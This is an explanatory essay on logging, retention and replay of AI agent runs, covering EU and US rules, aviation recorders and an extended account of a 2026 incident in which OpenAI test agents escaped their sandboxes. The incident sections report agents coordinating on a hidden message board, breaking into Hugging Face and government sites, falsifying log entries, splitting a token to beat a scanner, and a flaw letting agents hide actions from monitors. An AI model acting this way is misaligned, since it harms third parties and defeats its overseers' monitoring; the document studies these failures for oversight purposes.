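The rows for hosted agents could surprise a team that has negotiated zero retention. Anthropic lets customers with such an agreement use most ineligible features, but the agreement doesn't cover the data they use those features for. Agents also send data out through tools, and OpenAI points out that whoever runs an MCP server sets the retention policy for the data it receives.

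Providers can also narrow these agreements. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from specific customers for particular models, after written notice. Anthropic retains the results of its safety classifiers even where its agreement applies. Since June 2026 it has also required 30-day retention for Covered Models, which include Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 and their later versions. Anthropic's stated reason is that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt hoping one will work. Investigators have a similar reason to keep full text, because a run may look harmless until they compare it with others.

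### A mistake found after 103 days

Suppose the agent refunds $184 for the kettle on 10 July. The shop's accountants compare refunds with order totals once a quarter, and they find the mistake on 21 October, 103 days later. If the provider stored the conversation for 30 days, its copy expired on 9 August.

If the shop relied on that copy, it now has only the payment ledger, which doesn't show the reason for the amount. If it kept its own full text for 90 days, that text expired on 8 October, 13 days before anyone needed it. If it kept full text and snapshots for six months, an engineer can still replay the run, and can rerun the model if the provider still offers that version.

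Even with a complete record of its own, the shop can no longer check its log against the provider's copy. It may still have the encrypted reasoning, but the provider doesn't promise in its retention terms to decrypt it.

The provider's copy would rarely help with quarterly checks. With 30 days of text, a reviewer on 21 October could check only about the last nine of the 92 days from July to September. If refunds were spread evenly over the quarter, about 10% of them would still have a copy.

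The shop can calculate how long it needs its own text by adding the longest time before a review, the time the review takes and the time it needs to stop the deletion of relevant records. If the last step takes two weeks, the total is

92 + 21 + 14 = 127 days.

A weekly check that takes two days would reduce this to 7 + 2 + 14 = 23 days. Faster detection therefore improves privacy as well as safety. Customers may complain after the accountants' review, so the shop should also allow for the longest period in which they can dispute a payment.

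When someone reports a suspicious refund, the shop should immediately suspend deletion of that run, any linked runs, and the relevant snapshots and keys. It should also ask the provider that same day to preserve its copy. This works only if someone knows how to find the records. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that the policies cover a particular AI system or that anyone can retrieve its logs.

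### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's logging rules apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. A refund agent would normally fall outside them. *Article 12*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help companies monitor the system after release and during use.

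Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the article doesn't mention prompts, model outputs, snapshots or replay. The appliedAI Institute concludes that providers have to choose which data to log, based on the system's purpose and a risk assessment.

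*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough when people and AI systems work together on high-risk tasks. Many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight, which these logs may not show. For example, a hiring agent's log might record that a manager clicked "approve" but not whether she was supposed to check the candidate's qualifications or only the salary. The paper's argument is one reading of Article 12, whose text doesn't list such details.

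Two further articles set the retention period. Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, covers providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market under their own name. Article 26(6), on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, covers deployers, the organisations that use it. Both groups must keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the documentation required by financial services law.

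If another company hosts a bank's agent and the bank can see only a summary screen, the underlying logs may not be "under its control". The bank should therefore secure access to them in its contract.

These duties do not apply yet. The 2026 Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act, moved their start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit. For AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, they start on 2 August 2028. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, leaves Articles 12, 19 and 26 unchanged.

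Most high-risk systems already in use by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. A provider that gives an exempt agent wider permissions should check whether the change ends the exemption. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

The Omnibus also lets the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, order companies to keep any data it considers necessary to check compliance. This power covers systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. The AI Office has five years to penalise an infringement, so a company that deletes its logs after six months may lack the evidence to defend itself. Neither the retention orders nor the logging articles require anyone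 to be able to replay a run.

### Data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, restricts record-keeping. A company may collect personal data only for specified purposes, must limit it to what those purposes require, and may not keep it in identifiable form for longer than necessary. People can also ask for a copy of their data and, in many circumstances, for its deletion. Exceptions to the right to deletion include data that a company needs to meet a legal obligation or deal with legal claims.

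The GDPR doesn't specify how many days to keep records. The shop has to justify its own period, and the calculation above is a better justification than "in case we need it". The shop could document that it keeps full traces for 127 days to investigate payment errors, let only its investigators read them, and forbid their use for marketing. After that, it would delete the keys unless an investigation was open. Keeping everything for ten years in case some future replay tool could use it would be much harder to defend.

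The GDPR still applies to a log after names are replaced with labels if the shop can connect the labels to people. The same is true of hashed names or email addresses. Labels and hashes reduce the harm from a leak, but the shop still needs a reason to keep them and a date to delete them.

### US state laws, standards and guidance

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to companies that train the largest models. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. If a company redacts sensitive passages from a safety document it must publish, it must keep the unredacted information for five years. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline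 for incident reports.

These laws require reports and some documents, but they don't require developers to log agent runs or make them replayable. They also don't apply to a business that only uses a model. Still, a developer who has 72 hours to describe an incident can do so much more easily from readable traces than from a billing record.

ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI system logging, became available as a Draft International Standard in 2025. It covers what a logging system should be able to do and how to structure information about events, and it is meant to be used alongside a risk management system. Drafts can change before publication, so a buyer should ask any supplier that claims to follow the standard which version it follows. Because the standard is about logging, following it wouldn't show that a team can replay its agents' runs.

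Singapore published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework is voluntary and advises organisations to limit what agents can access, decide which actions a person must approve, and monitor agents after deployment. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology began an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026. Neither step created a legal duty to replay agent runs.

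### Recorders on aircraft and in automated cars

In two other industries, a machine normally may not operate without a working recorder. US airlines must equip large passenger jets with a flight data recorder, which has to hold at least the last 25 hours of operation, and a cockpit voice recorder, which for many years needed to hold only two hours.

The two-hour limit caused the same problem as the shop's expired logs. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines aircraft in flight. The crew landed safely, but nobody switched off the voice recorder in time and it recorded over the crew's conversation. Congress required a move to 25-hour voice recorders later that year.

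An aircraft with a broken recorder can keep flying for a short time. US rules typically give the airline three flight days (calendar days on which the aircraft flies at least once) to repair one recorder if the other works. European rules typically allow up to eight more flights within 72 hours. These rules avoid stranding an aircraft far from a repair shop without letting the airline postpone the repair indefinitely.

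UN Regulation 157 applies to cars that can keep their lane and control their speed without constant attention from the driver. Each car must have a data storage system for automated driving, and the driver can switch on the automated mode only if that system is working. The storage system records when the automation starts and stops, when and why it asks the driver to take over, and when it begins an emergency manoeuvre. It also logs detected collisions and serious failures. Each entry has a date and time, and investigators can identify the version of the automated-driving software.

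This record can show whether the car or the driver was in control at a given moment. It doesn't contain everything the car's cameras captured, so it isn't enough to fully replay the decision to brake. It is closer to the permission events in an agent's log than to a complete trace. Flight recorders contain far more detail, but they can't show whether a pilot would make the same choice again.

Some parts of these regimes carry over well to agents: the recorder is separate from the controls, someone checks that it works before use, and a fixed deadline applies when it breaks. Aviation also limits access to sensitive recordings. US accident investigators may publish relevant parts of a cockpit transcript but not the audio. An agent's operator could similarly publish an account of an incident while keeping customers' messages private.

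Other parts of the comparison with flight recorders apply less well to agents. A flight data recorder stores a defined set of measurements connected by physics that engineers understand, whereas an agent's record is open-ended text, and the same text can lead the model to different decisions. A cockpit recorder mostly captures crew members who know it is there, but an agent's log may include information about thousands of customers and the people they mention.

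The grace period also needs adjusting. At 10,000 refunds a month, three days without logging would leave about 1,000 refunds unrecorded. Suspending automatic refunds would cost the shop less than grounding an aircraft costs an airline, because the harness can send every refund to an employee for approval until logging works again.

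## What investigators could reconstruct after the 2026 incidents

Logs help only if someone reads them in time and can explain what they contain. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI had logs of what its agents did, including their raw reasoning, but took nine days to connect them to the break-in. Outside investigators later studied about 1,300 of the agents' traces, which they call transcripts, but some important questions still have no firm answer.

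The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to attack a program through one specified flaw. Each agent had its own sandbox without direct internet access, but all could install software from Artifactory, a package server inside OpenAI. The agents found ways to use this server to leave each other messages and reach the internet.

### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

Hugging Face had a record of what happened on its own servers. Its forensic analysis found roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI, not Hugging Face, had the prompts and model outputs behind those actions, along with security alerts and the contents of its own package server. More evidence was on other companies' systems, including a storage account where the agents kept credentials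 and files.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes how the two companies connected the evidence. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the intrusion had affected its data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity by accounts associated with the package server. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found the storage account. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved from that account. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials replaced, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in its response to the intrusion.

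The matching credentials were a strong clue but not proof. The agents had found 14 other users' credentials in a public dataset, where anyone could have copied them, so two unrelated intruders might have held the same ones. But Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account in its own investigation, which makes a coincidence very unlikely. Both companies had these details in their records, but nobody connected them until OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the credentials.

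### Eight days without an alert

The agents had been misusing the package server for months before the intrusion, and some OpenAI staff had noticed.

| Date (2026) | Event | Days before OpenAI made the connection |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents | 69 |
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the messages, and forbidden internet access | 55 |
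| 27 June | An alert leads responders to the message board; the test continues | 23 |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find an administrator-level break-in on the server | 15 |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests | 13 |
| 11 July | An agent runs a first command on a Hugging Face server | 9 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 4 |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the tests | 1 |
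| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion | 0 |

The first command ran at 16:07 UTC on 11 July, and the alert came at 12:03 on 19 July, seven days and 20 hours later. Once staff were investigating, the logs were good enough for them to make the connection in about a day, so most of the delay occurred because nobody was looking.

On 27 June, by contrast, responders investigated and worked out that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the package server to exchange messages and move through the network, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. In early July, OpenAI repaired the server without its incident-response leaders realising that the message board existed or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some of them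 could have led to an earlier response.

OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the intrusion. This suggests that the record contained enough to raise an alarm. But OpenAI developed that system after it knew what had happened, and the figure does not show how many false alarms the system would have raised in the same period. The outside investigators did not check OpenAI's claims.

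### Six days at OpenAI

The investigators were two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their three visits to OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August, six days on site in total. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, and from over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left on the main message board. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

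OpenAI set the dates for the investigation, agreed on the questions with the investigators, and could redact non-public information from the published report. Fortune (2026) notes that the scope excluded a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which continued after the period under review. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them a much larger set of transcripts for the third visit.

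On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test whether these were enough, they sampled messages from the board and looked for the run that had written each one. They found the run for only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six, and a larger sample suggested that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

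For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every ExploitGym run in the period that mentioned the board's location. The search returned 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. They repeated the test with 100 random messages. This time they found the exact action that wrote the message for 93 of them, and the responsible agent but not the action for six more.

The check compared the transcripts with the message board, an outside record, just as the refund agent's log can be compared with the payment ledger. A result of 93 out of 100 is consistent with a true figure between about 86% and 97%. Wijk and colleagues put the figure at a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the run, partly because container resets had erased recent steps, and some ended too early. The check could not cover agents that never used the main board. Some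 agents also exchanged files through outside services, although the investigators believe this was a small share of the communication.

The investigators had first thought that "PHASEONE", a word that often appeared in the messages, referred to a stage in a large project. From the fuller set of transcripts, they learned that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. They also found small falsified entries, apparently tests, in roughly 7% of the transcripts, although OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use.

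### Times that nobody recorded

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. Wijk and colleagues therefore estimated them from moments when an agent had seen the time, for example by running a command that displays the date.

Suppose an agent saw 10:00 at action 200 and 10:20 at action 240. Spacing the actions evenly puts action 230 at 10:15. But if action 235 was a download that took 15 of those 20 minutes, action 230 happened at about 10:04.

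To measure the errors in estimated times, the investigators hid known times and estimated them from the known times on either side. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly covers the easier parts of a run, and Wijk and colleagues expect that a few other estimates are also wrong by hours. The estimates are accurate enough to show how the attack grew from hour to hour, but not always to show which of two agents acted first. Tracing which agent wrote a message and which agents then read it is a safer way to establish the order.

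Exact times can mislead if two accounts date different events. OpenAI dates the first post on the July message board to 16:01 on 8 July, while Wijk and colleagues date the first message on the main board to about 23:00. These are probably different events, since Wijk and colleagues report that the agent that founded the board discovered it could create folders on the server seven hours before it used a folder name to ask for help.

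### Whether the earlier messages still exist

Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before 6 July. OpenAI switched to a new package server that day. The company told the investigators that the switch had erased all earlier messages.

OpenAI's technical report states that the company took the old server offline on 5 July and preserved its storage. The report also quotes a message from 12 May, in which an agent asks others to upload a missing file, and dates further exchanges to June. At least some evidence of the earlier messages has therefore survived, either in the preserved storage or in other logs.

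Both statements can be true, because the new server could have started empty while the old server's storage remained intact. OpenAI does not state whether that storage contains the complete message board, or whether the investigators could have had access to it. The erasure kept agents on the new server from reading the old messages, but investigators may still be able to recover them.

The messages on the old board could help explain the attack. According to OpenAI, the agents that started the new board ran on a model that was in training while the old board was in use. Comparing the two boards might show how much of the July behaviour agents had already practised, but questions about training were outside the investigators' scope.

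The copy of the new board may also be incomplete. OpenAI made it on 20 July, a day after agents gained control of the machines that ran the server. The investigators found that agents had tried to delete messages, but found no successful attempts. They had no transcripts from 19 July, so they could not rule out later deletions. On 19 July the agents also read credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool, which is a good argument for keeping logs where agents cannot reach them.

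### Handing the reading to AI

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. Even at two million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would contain 2.6 billion tokens. A person reading 300 tokens a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 72 years to read them all. At the highest rate OpenAI allowed the investigators, 400 million tokens a minute, a model could in principle process them in under seven minutes.

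Wijk and colleagues therefore had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. They estimate that they used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided for free. This is roughly $300 per transcript, including repeated analyses of the same text.

These AI analysts searched the full set of billions of tokens for 12 types of behaviour, such as deceiving people or deleting messages, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Six days was too short for the investigators to read and check all of it, and they did not have time to use much of what three of the searches produced on the final visit.

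The analysts also made mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified entries, which were found only in follow-up work.

The analysts also made errors of judgement. In one run, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues found that the analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about.

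GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. The investigators did not catch an analyst lying, but aren't confident they would have noticed. They believe a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but that the investigation could not have been done in six days without AI.

The findings depend on the analysts to different degrees. The investigators could compare their estimated times for 20 actions with exact times from OpenAI, and OpenAI repeated their first coverage test with a larger sample. For most of the accounts of what individual agents did and why, they had only spot checks. A team that uses AI to read its logs could measure the AI's accuracy better by including some runs whose contents the team already knows and counting how many the AI describes correctly.

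### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Accounts of the agents' goal differ. The Decoder wrote in July that it was to steal test solutions, and OpenAI's report also describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal answers. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents' main goal was to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

Their argument is based on what the agents already knew. Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret code that counted as a correct answer, so they had little use for an answer key. But they believed the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject a code they had obtained in a forbidden way, and they hoped data on Hugging Face would show them how to get past this check. OpenAI had no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the code.

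Hugging Face's logs would show downloads of test data under either explanation. Only the messages and reasoning favour the second, which shows how much they add to a record of actions. This evidence isn't conclusive, because written reasoning can leave out real influences and the AI analysts chose many of the passages the investigators read.

Rerunning the agents would be a more direct test. An investigator could restore some of them to a point before the attack, in an isolated copy, and tell half of them that the scoring program checked only the code. If far fewer of that half joined the attack, the agents' mistaken belief was probably a major cause. Wijk and colleagues had a readable trace but could not restart a run with a change, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model and said that even its own researchers could no longer use it. METR had proposed in July that investigators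 should be able to run the models involved and search their training data.

OpenAI had wider access and provides evidence about the conditions that led to the attack. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model has ever solved. Those 198 make up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so each was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other tasks. This suggests that agents went to the board because they had been given impossible tasks. Agents also work longer on tasks they can't solve, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to end up on the board in longer runs.

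OpenAI also reviewed earlier training runs and found cases where a model earned a reward after cheating or breaking out of its intended tools. This behaviour became more common as training went on. In preliminary tests after the incident, the tendency to break into systems outside the task fell by more than 99% when OpenAI used the harness and system prompt of its commercial coding agent. These results help explain why agents in this test were likely to misbehave, but not why a particular agent joined the attack.

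At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that the analysts had identified as the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators suspect that an outside process ended the runs, but they don't know which one. They might have found out if the logs had recorded why each run ended.

### Incidents that surfaced months later

The search for other incidents has taken much longer. By mid-September OpenAI had found about two dozen cases of agents acting in undesirable ways, according to a person quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (25 September). The number was still rising as staff went through internal logs. OpenAI said the review would take months.

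OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government health data portal in June. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI discovered the break-in in August and reported it on 10 September in an email to a general government inbox. That was 72 to 101 days after the break-in, so any access log kept for only 60 days would have expired.

OpenAI found these cases in logs it already had, so the delay came from searching them. Searching old logs for behaviour that nobody has thought of yet is hard. OpenAI says its reviews, which cover millions of runs, became better at finding this kind of behaviour once it knew what had happened at Hugging Face. But a search for known signs can miss incidents that took a different form, just as the first selection of transcripts missed most of the activity on the message board.

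The way a company organises a review also affects what it finds. Two people familiar with OpenAI's investigation told Reuters that it was tightly controlled and shaped by lawyers. Reuters earlier reported that the lawyers discouraged investigators from looking into other incidents, which OpenAI denies. Axios reports that several state attorneys general have asked the company to preserve internal documents. The request should protect the evidence from routine deletion while the review continues.

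### Investigations from public traces

Outsiders with no access to OpenAI's logs found many of the incidents first. In early September, the Nightingale collective found messages on a German wiki that appeared to come from OpenAI's agents (Fortune, 2026). Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports a total of 18,000 messages under 3,700 names over six weeks.

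The messages were public, so researchers could read what the agents had told each other. But the 3,700 names may not represent 3,700 agents, since one agent can use several names and two can use the same one. Wijk and colleagues could largely settle the same question for the message board because they had the transcripts, which showed that a name usually belonged to one agent. Researchers also saw signs on the wiki that OpenAI employees had noticed the activity and shut the agents down, but confirming that would require the company's internal records.

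The wiki then helped others find more sites. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the published data to his own AI agent and had it search the web for the same odd names and repeated phrases. A group he belongs to says it has traced likely activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told reporters he had found 18, according to The Express Tribune (2026).

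Linking these traces to OpenAI requires some inference. Investigators traced some of the activity to internet addresses at Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses, but many other companies use it too. Names and phrases are also easy to copy once they are public. Reuters could not verify every claim, although all the investigators it spoke to had counted more than ten sites and most agreed on a core group.

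Comparing the investigators' lists could give a rough idea of how many sites remain unknown. If one list has 18 sites, another has 14 and they share 10, and if the two searches were independent, the estimated total is

18 × 14 / 10 ≈ 25.

The two lists together contain 22 sites, so about three would still be missing. The overlap of 10 is an assumption, and the real searches were not independent, since researchers used each other's findings and looked for the same phrases. This increases the overlap between the lists, so the estimate is probably too low.

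Transluce, an AI research nonprofit, found that agents it linked to OpenAI had bypassed controls against automated visitors at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. This was separate from the break-in Albanese described. Transluce also reported a failed attempt to hack a civil rights website of the US Department of Education. OpenAI told Reuters that much of the activity in Transluce's report overlapped with cases at various stages of its own review. Outsiders can't tell from public traces which of those cases OpenAI had already found.

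## Deciding whether to refuse an increase in autonomy

The refund shop has one advantage over OpenAI in July, which is that it can examine its records before it gives its agent more freedom. Its team wants the agent to issue refunds of up to $200 without an employee's approval. Under Nakrani's rule, that nobody should grant autonomy they can't reconstruct, the decision depends on those records. The argument for the rule has five premises and a conclusion:

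1. More autonomy removes checks during a run, so people have to find and explain more of the errors afterwards.
2. Unless they can reconstruct runs, they can't verify the past results that justify the increase.
3. They can't repair the failures they find.
4. They can't limit the harm.
5. They can't establish who was responsible.
6. An organisation in this position should therefore refuse to give the agent more autonomy.

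Even a very reliable agent could fail this test if its operator cannot show that it is reliable. But each premise has exceptions, which affect when it makes sense to refuse.

### What the employee's approval adds

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) support the first premise, arguing that an agent can become more autonomous only if people direct or oversee it less often or less strongly.

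Published scales of autonomy measure different things. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), some rate how well the agent performs, some describe the agent's role, and others describe the user's role. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines its levels by the user's role. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a scale from ExxonMobil that rates what the company allows an agent to do, separately from what the agent can do.

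| Level | Feng and colleagues: the user's role | Zheng and colleagues: what people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator, who plans the work and asks the agent for help | Carry out the task and call the agent for single steps |
| 2 | Collaborator, who shares the planning and the work | Decide and act, with advice from the agent |
| 3 | Consultant, who gives feedback while the agent leads | Supervise actions, which need approval, a way to undo them or some other protection |
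| 4 | Approver, who solves problems and signs off consequential actions | Set goals and limits, without approving individual actions |
| 5 | Observer, who can read the logs and switch the agent off | Set policies, within which the agent runs operations |

On Feng and colleagues' scale, the refund agent is now at level 4, because an employee approves every refund. It would arguably stay there under the plan, since she would still approve refunds above $200. On ExxonMobil's scale, it would probably move from level 3 to level 4, because it would make payments that nobody approves and the shop can't easily reverse. The level number alone may not show the change, so the shop should list the actions that nobody would check anymore.

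How much the shop loses also depends on how carefully the employee checks requests. Feng and colleagues warn that people who approve many actions may start to do so without thinking, and that a person's involvement can make the result worse on very complex tasks. The shop can test how carefully she checks by adding 50 deliberately wrong requests to her queue, with payments switched off. The plan would remove a real safeguard if she rejects 45 of them, but very little if she rejects three, since her checks would already be missing most wrong requests.

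Code can do part of her work. A check that compares each refund with the order total would have stopped the $184 refund for the $48 kettle. It can't determine whether a photograph shows a cracked lid, so the first premise still applies to that part of the decision.

### Whether good results are enough

Suppose the team bases its case on a two-month trial with kitchen goods. The agent requested 4,000 refunds and the employee rejected nine. The shop later found that three of the refunds she had approved were wrong.

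The shop can verify some of these results by comparing the payment ledger with the order totals, without reading any traces. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind proposal to delegate a task only if its outcome can be checked automatically. By that standard, the shop could let the agent choose the amount of a refund, but not decide whether a customer's story is true.

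Traces are more useful than the ledger for predicting whether the good results will continue. Suppose they show that in 600 of the 4,000 runs, the agent never looked up the delivery date. All 600 refunds were correct, but only because those customers happened to write within 30 days. The ledger would look the same if the agent had checked every date. Wrong refunds would appear only when late claims arrived, possibly after the employee had stopped checking the agent's work.

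A list of approvals has a similar weakness. Huang points out that it might show 47 approved operations but not what they led to. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example. A model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem, but a scanner detected an access token and blocked it. The model then split the token into two pieces and rejoined them when the program ran. A reviewer would have to follow the whole sequence to recognise what the model was doing.

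Shops let employees issue refunds although nobody can replay an employee's thinking. This is a good argument against requiring a full explanation of every decision a model makes, but a weaker one against requiring a trace. Companies usually ask for receipts from people they let spend large sums. A shop can also question an employee about a strange refund and compare her answer with what colleagues saw, whereas an agent's later explanation may have little to do with its earlier decision. And one employee can process only so many refunds, while every run of the agent uses the same model and may repeat the same mistake thousands of times.

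### Repairs without an exact replay

In *The agent observability gap*, Khare describes a coding agent that changed 47 files in 12 directories, after which the software failed to build. He searched the terminal output for twenty minutes, never found the cause, and started over. He lost little because he could discard the files, but he learned nothing that would prevent the next failure.

The third premise is too strong, however, because a team can sometimes repair an effect without knowing its cause. The check against the order total stops excessive refunds whether the model copied the wrong number or the customer planted an instruction. But if the team can't reconstruct the run, the cause remains, and the same fault may next send a refund to the wrong customer.

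A team doesn't need an exact replay to test a repair. OpenAI paused internal access to the model that split the token after several incidents. In another incident, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, but it followed a public project's instructions to post them on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox to do this.

OpenAI used these failures to write new tests, and trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs. It also gave users more control and added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it. It then put the model back into a few of the environments where it had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity and restored limited access.

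Because these were live reruns, the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges this and that it could not reconstruct the environments perfectly. A rerun in which the model behaves well doesn't test whether the monitor catches misbehaviour, and OpenAI doesn't say how many reruns it did. One action the monitor missed was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out before taking effect. Zvi argues in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that developers should count an attempt as an incident even if something prevents it, which would make this result look worse.

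In October, OpenAI tested a newer monitoring system on the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Replaying recorded activity tests the monitor more directly because the behaviour doesn't vary, but it can't show what the agents would have done if someone had interrupted them.

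### Limits on harm and responsibility

The shop can limit its losses without understanding the agent's runs if the payment service refuses to pay out more than $5,000 a day from the agent's account. The shop can then lose at most $150,000 in a 30-day month. The $200 limit on each refund is not enough by itself, because 10,000 refunds a month at $200 each would come to $2 million.

Reconstruction helps the shop find how far a problem has spread. If an investigator finds that a shortened order record caused one bad refund, the shop can search its traces for other runs with shortened records. Without knowing the cause, it would have to review every refund. Spending limits also don't prevent other kinds of harm, such as a reply that reveals one customer's address to another.

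Whether people can undo an action matters as much as its size. ExxonMobil has a system that finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. Zheng and colleagues think it can plan and complete whole repairs alone, but the company requires people to supervise it because a bad repair can corrupt other data. The researchers consider supervised repairs acceptable because staff can check the results against a reliable source and reverse them, and because the system keeps audit records that nobody can alter. A second system, which helps engineers choose equipment for oil wells, may only give advice. Nobody can check its outputs independently, and a wrongly sized part can't be changed once it is down the well.

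A list of the changes may be enough of a log for an agent that renames files in a backed-up folder. But some actions are easy to reverse only for a limited time. For example, a programmer can easily undo an agent's code change until the company releases the software to customers.

The fifth premise is the weakest. The shop owes the customer a correct refund whatever the record shows, and it can decide in advance which manager will answer for the agent's mistakes. ExxonMobil similarly sets an agent's autonomy no higher than the accountability it is willing to accept. The record is needed when several people or companies could be at fault. It may show, for example, that the model provider's service worked properly and the shop's own harness removed the price.

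### Unread logs and the cost of refusing

A complete record can create false confidence if nobody examines it, as OpenAI's experience in July showed. A test of the record therefore has to include someone using it.

The agent may also interfere with the record. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, argues that people who treat an agent as a possible adversary should regard its transcripts as untrusted input and protect the systems that record and display them as carefully as other critical security systems. Rein notes that current agents still seem fairly bad at hiding what they do.

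Weaknesses in these systems can be hard for their owners to notice. METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. They assessed the system as it stood on and before 21 July. On 20 July, OpenAI had written that it had observed no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access to its long-running model. The flaw makes this lack of observed problems weaker evidence, though it doesn't show that OpenAI's statement was wrong. OpenAI says it has since fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

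Refusing an increase has drawbacks too. If employees spend two minutes checking each of 10,000 refunds a month, they need about 333 hours. At $25 an hour, this costs about $8,300, and customers wait longer for their money. The employees may also become less careful, leaving the shop paying for checks that no longer work.

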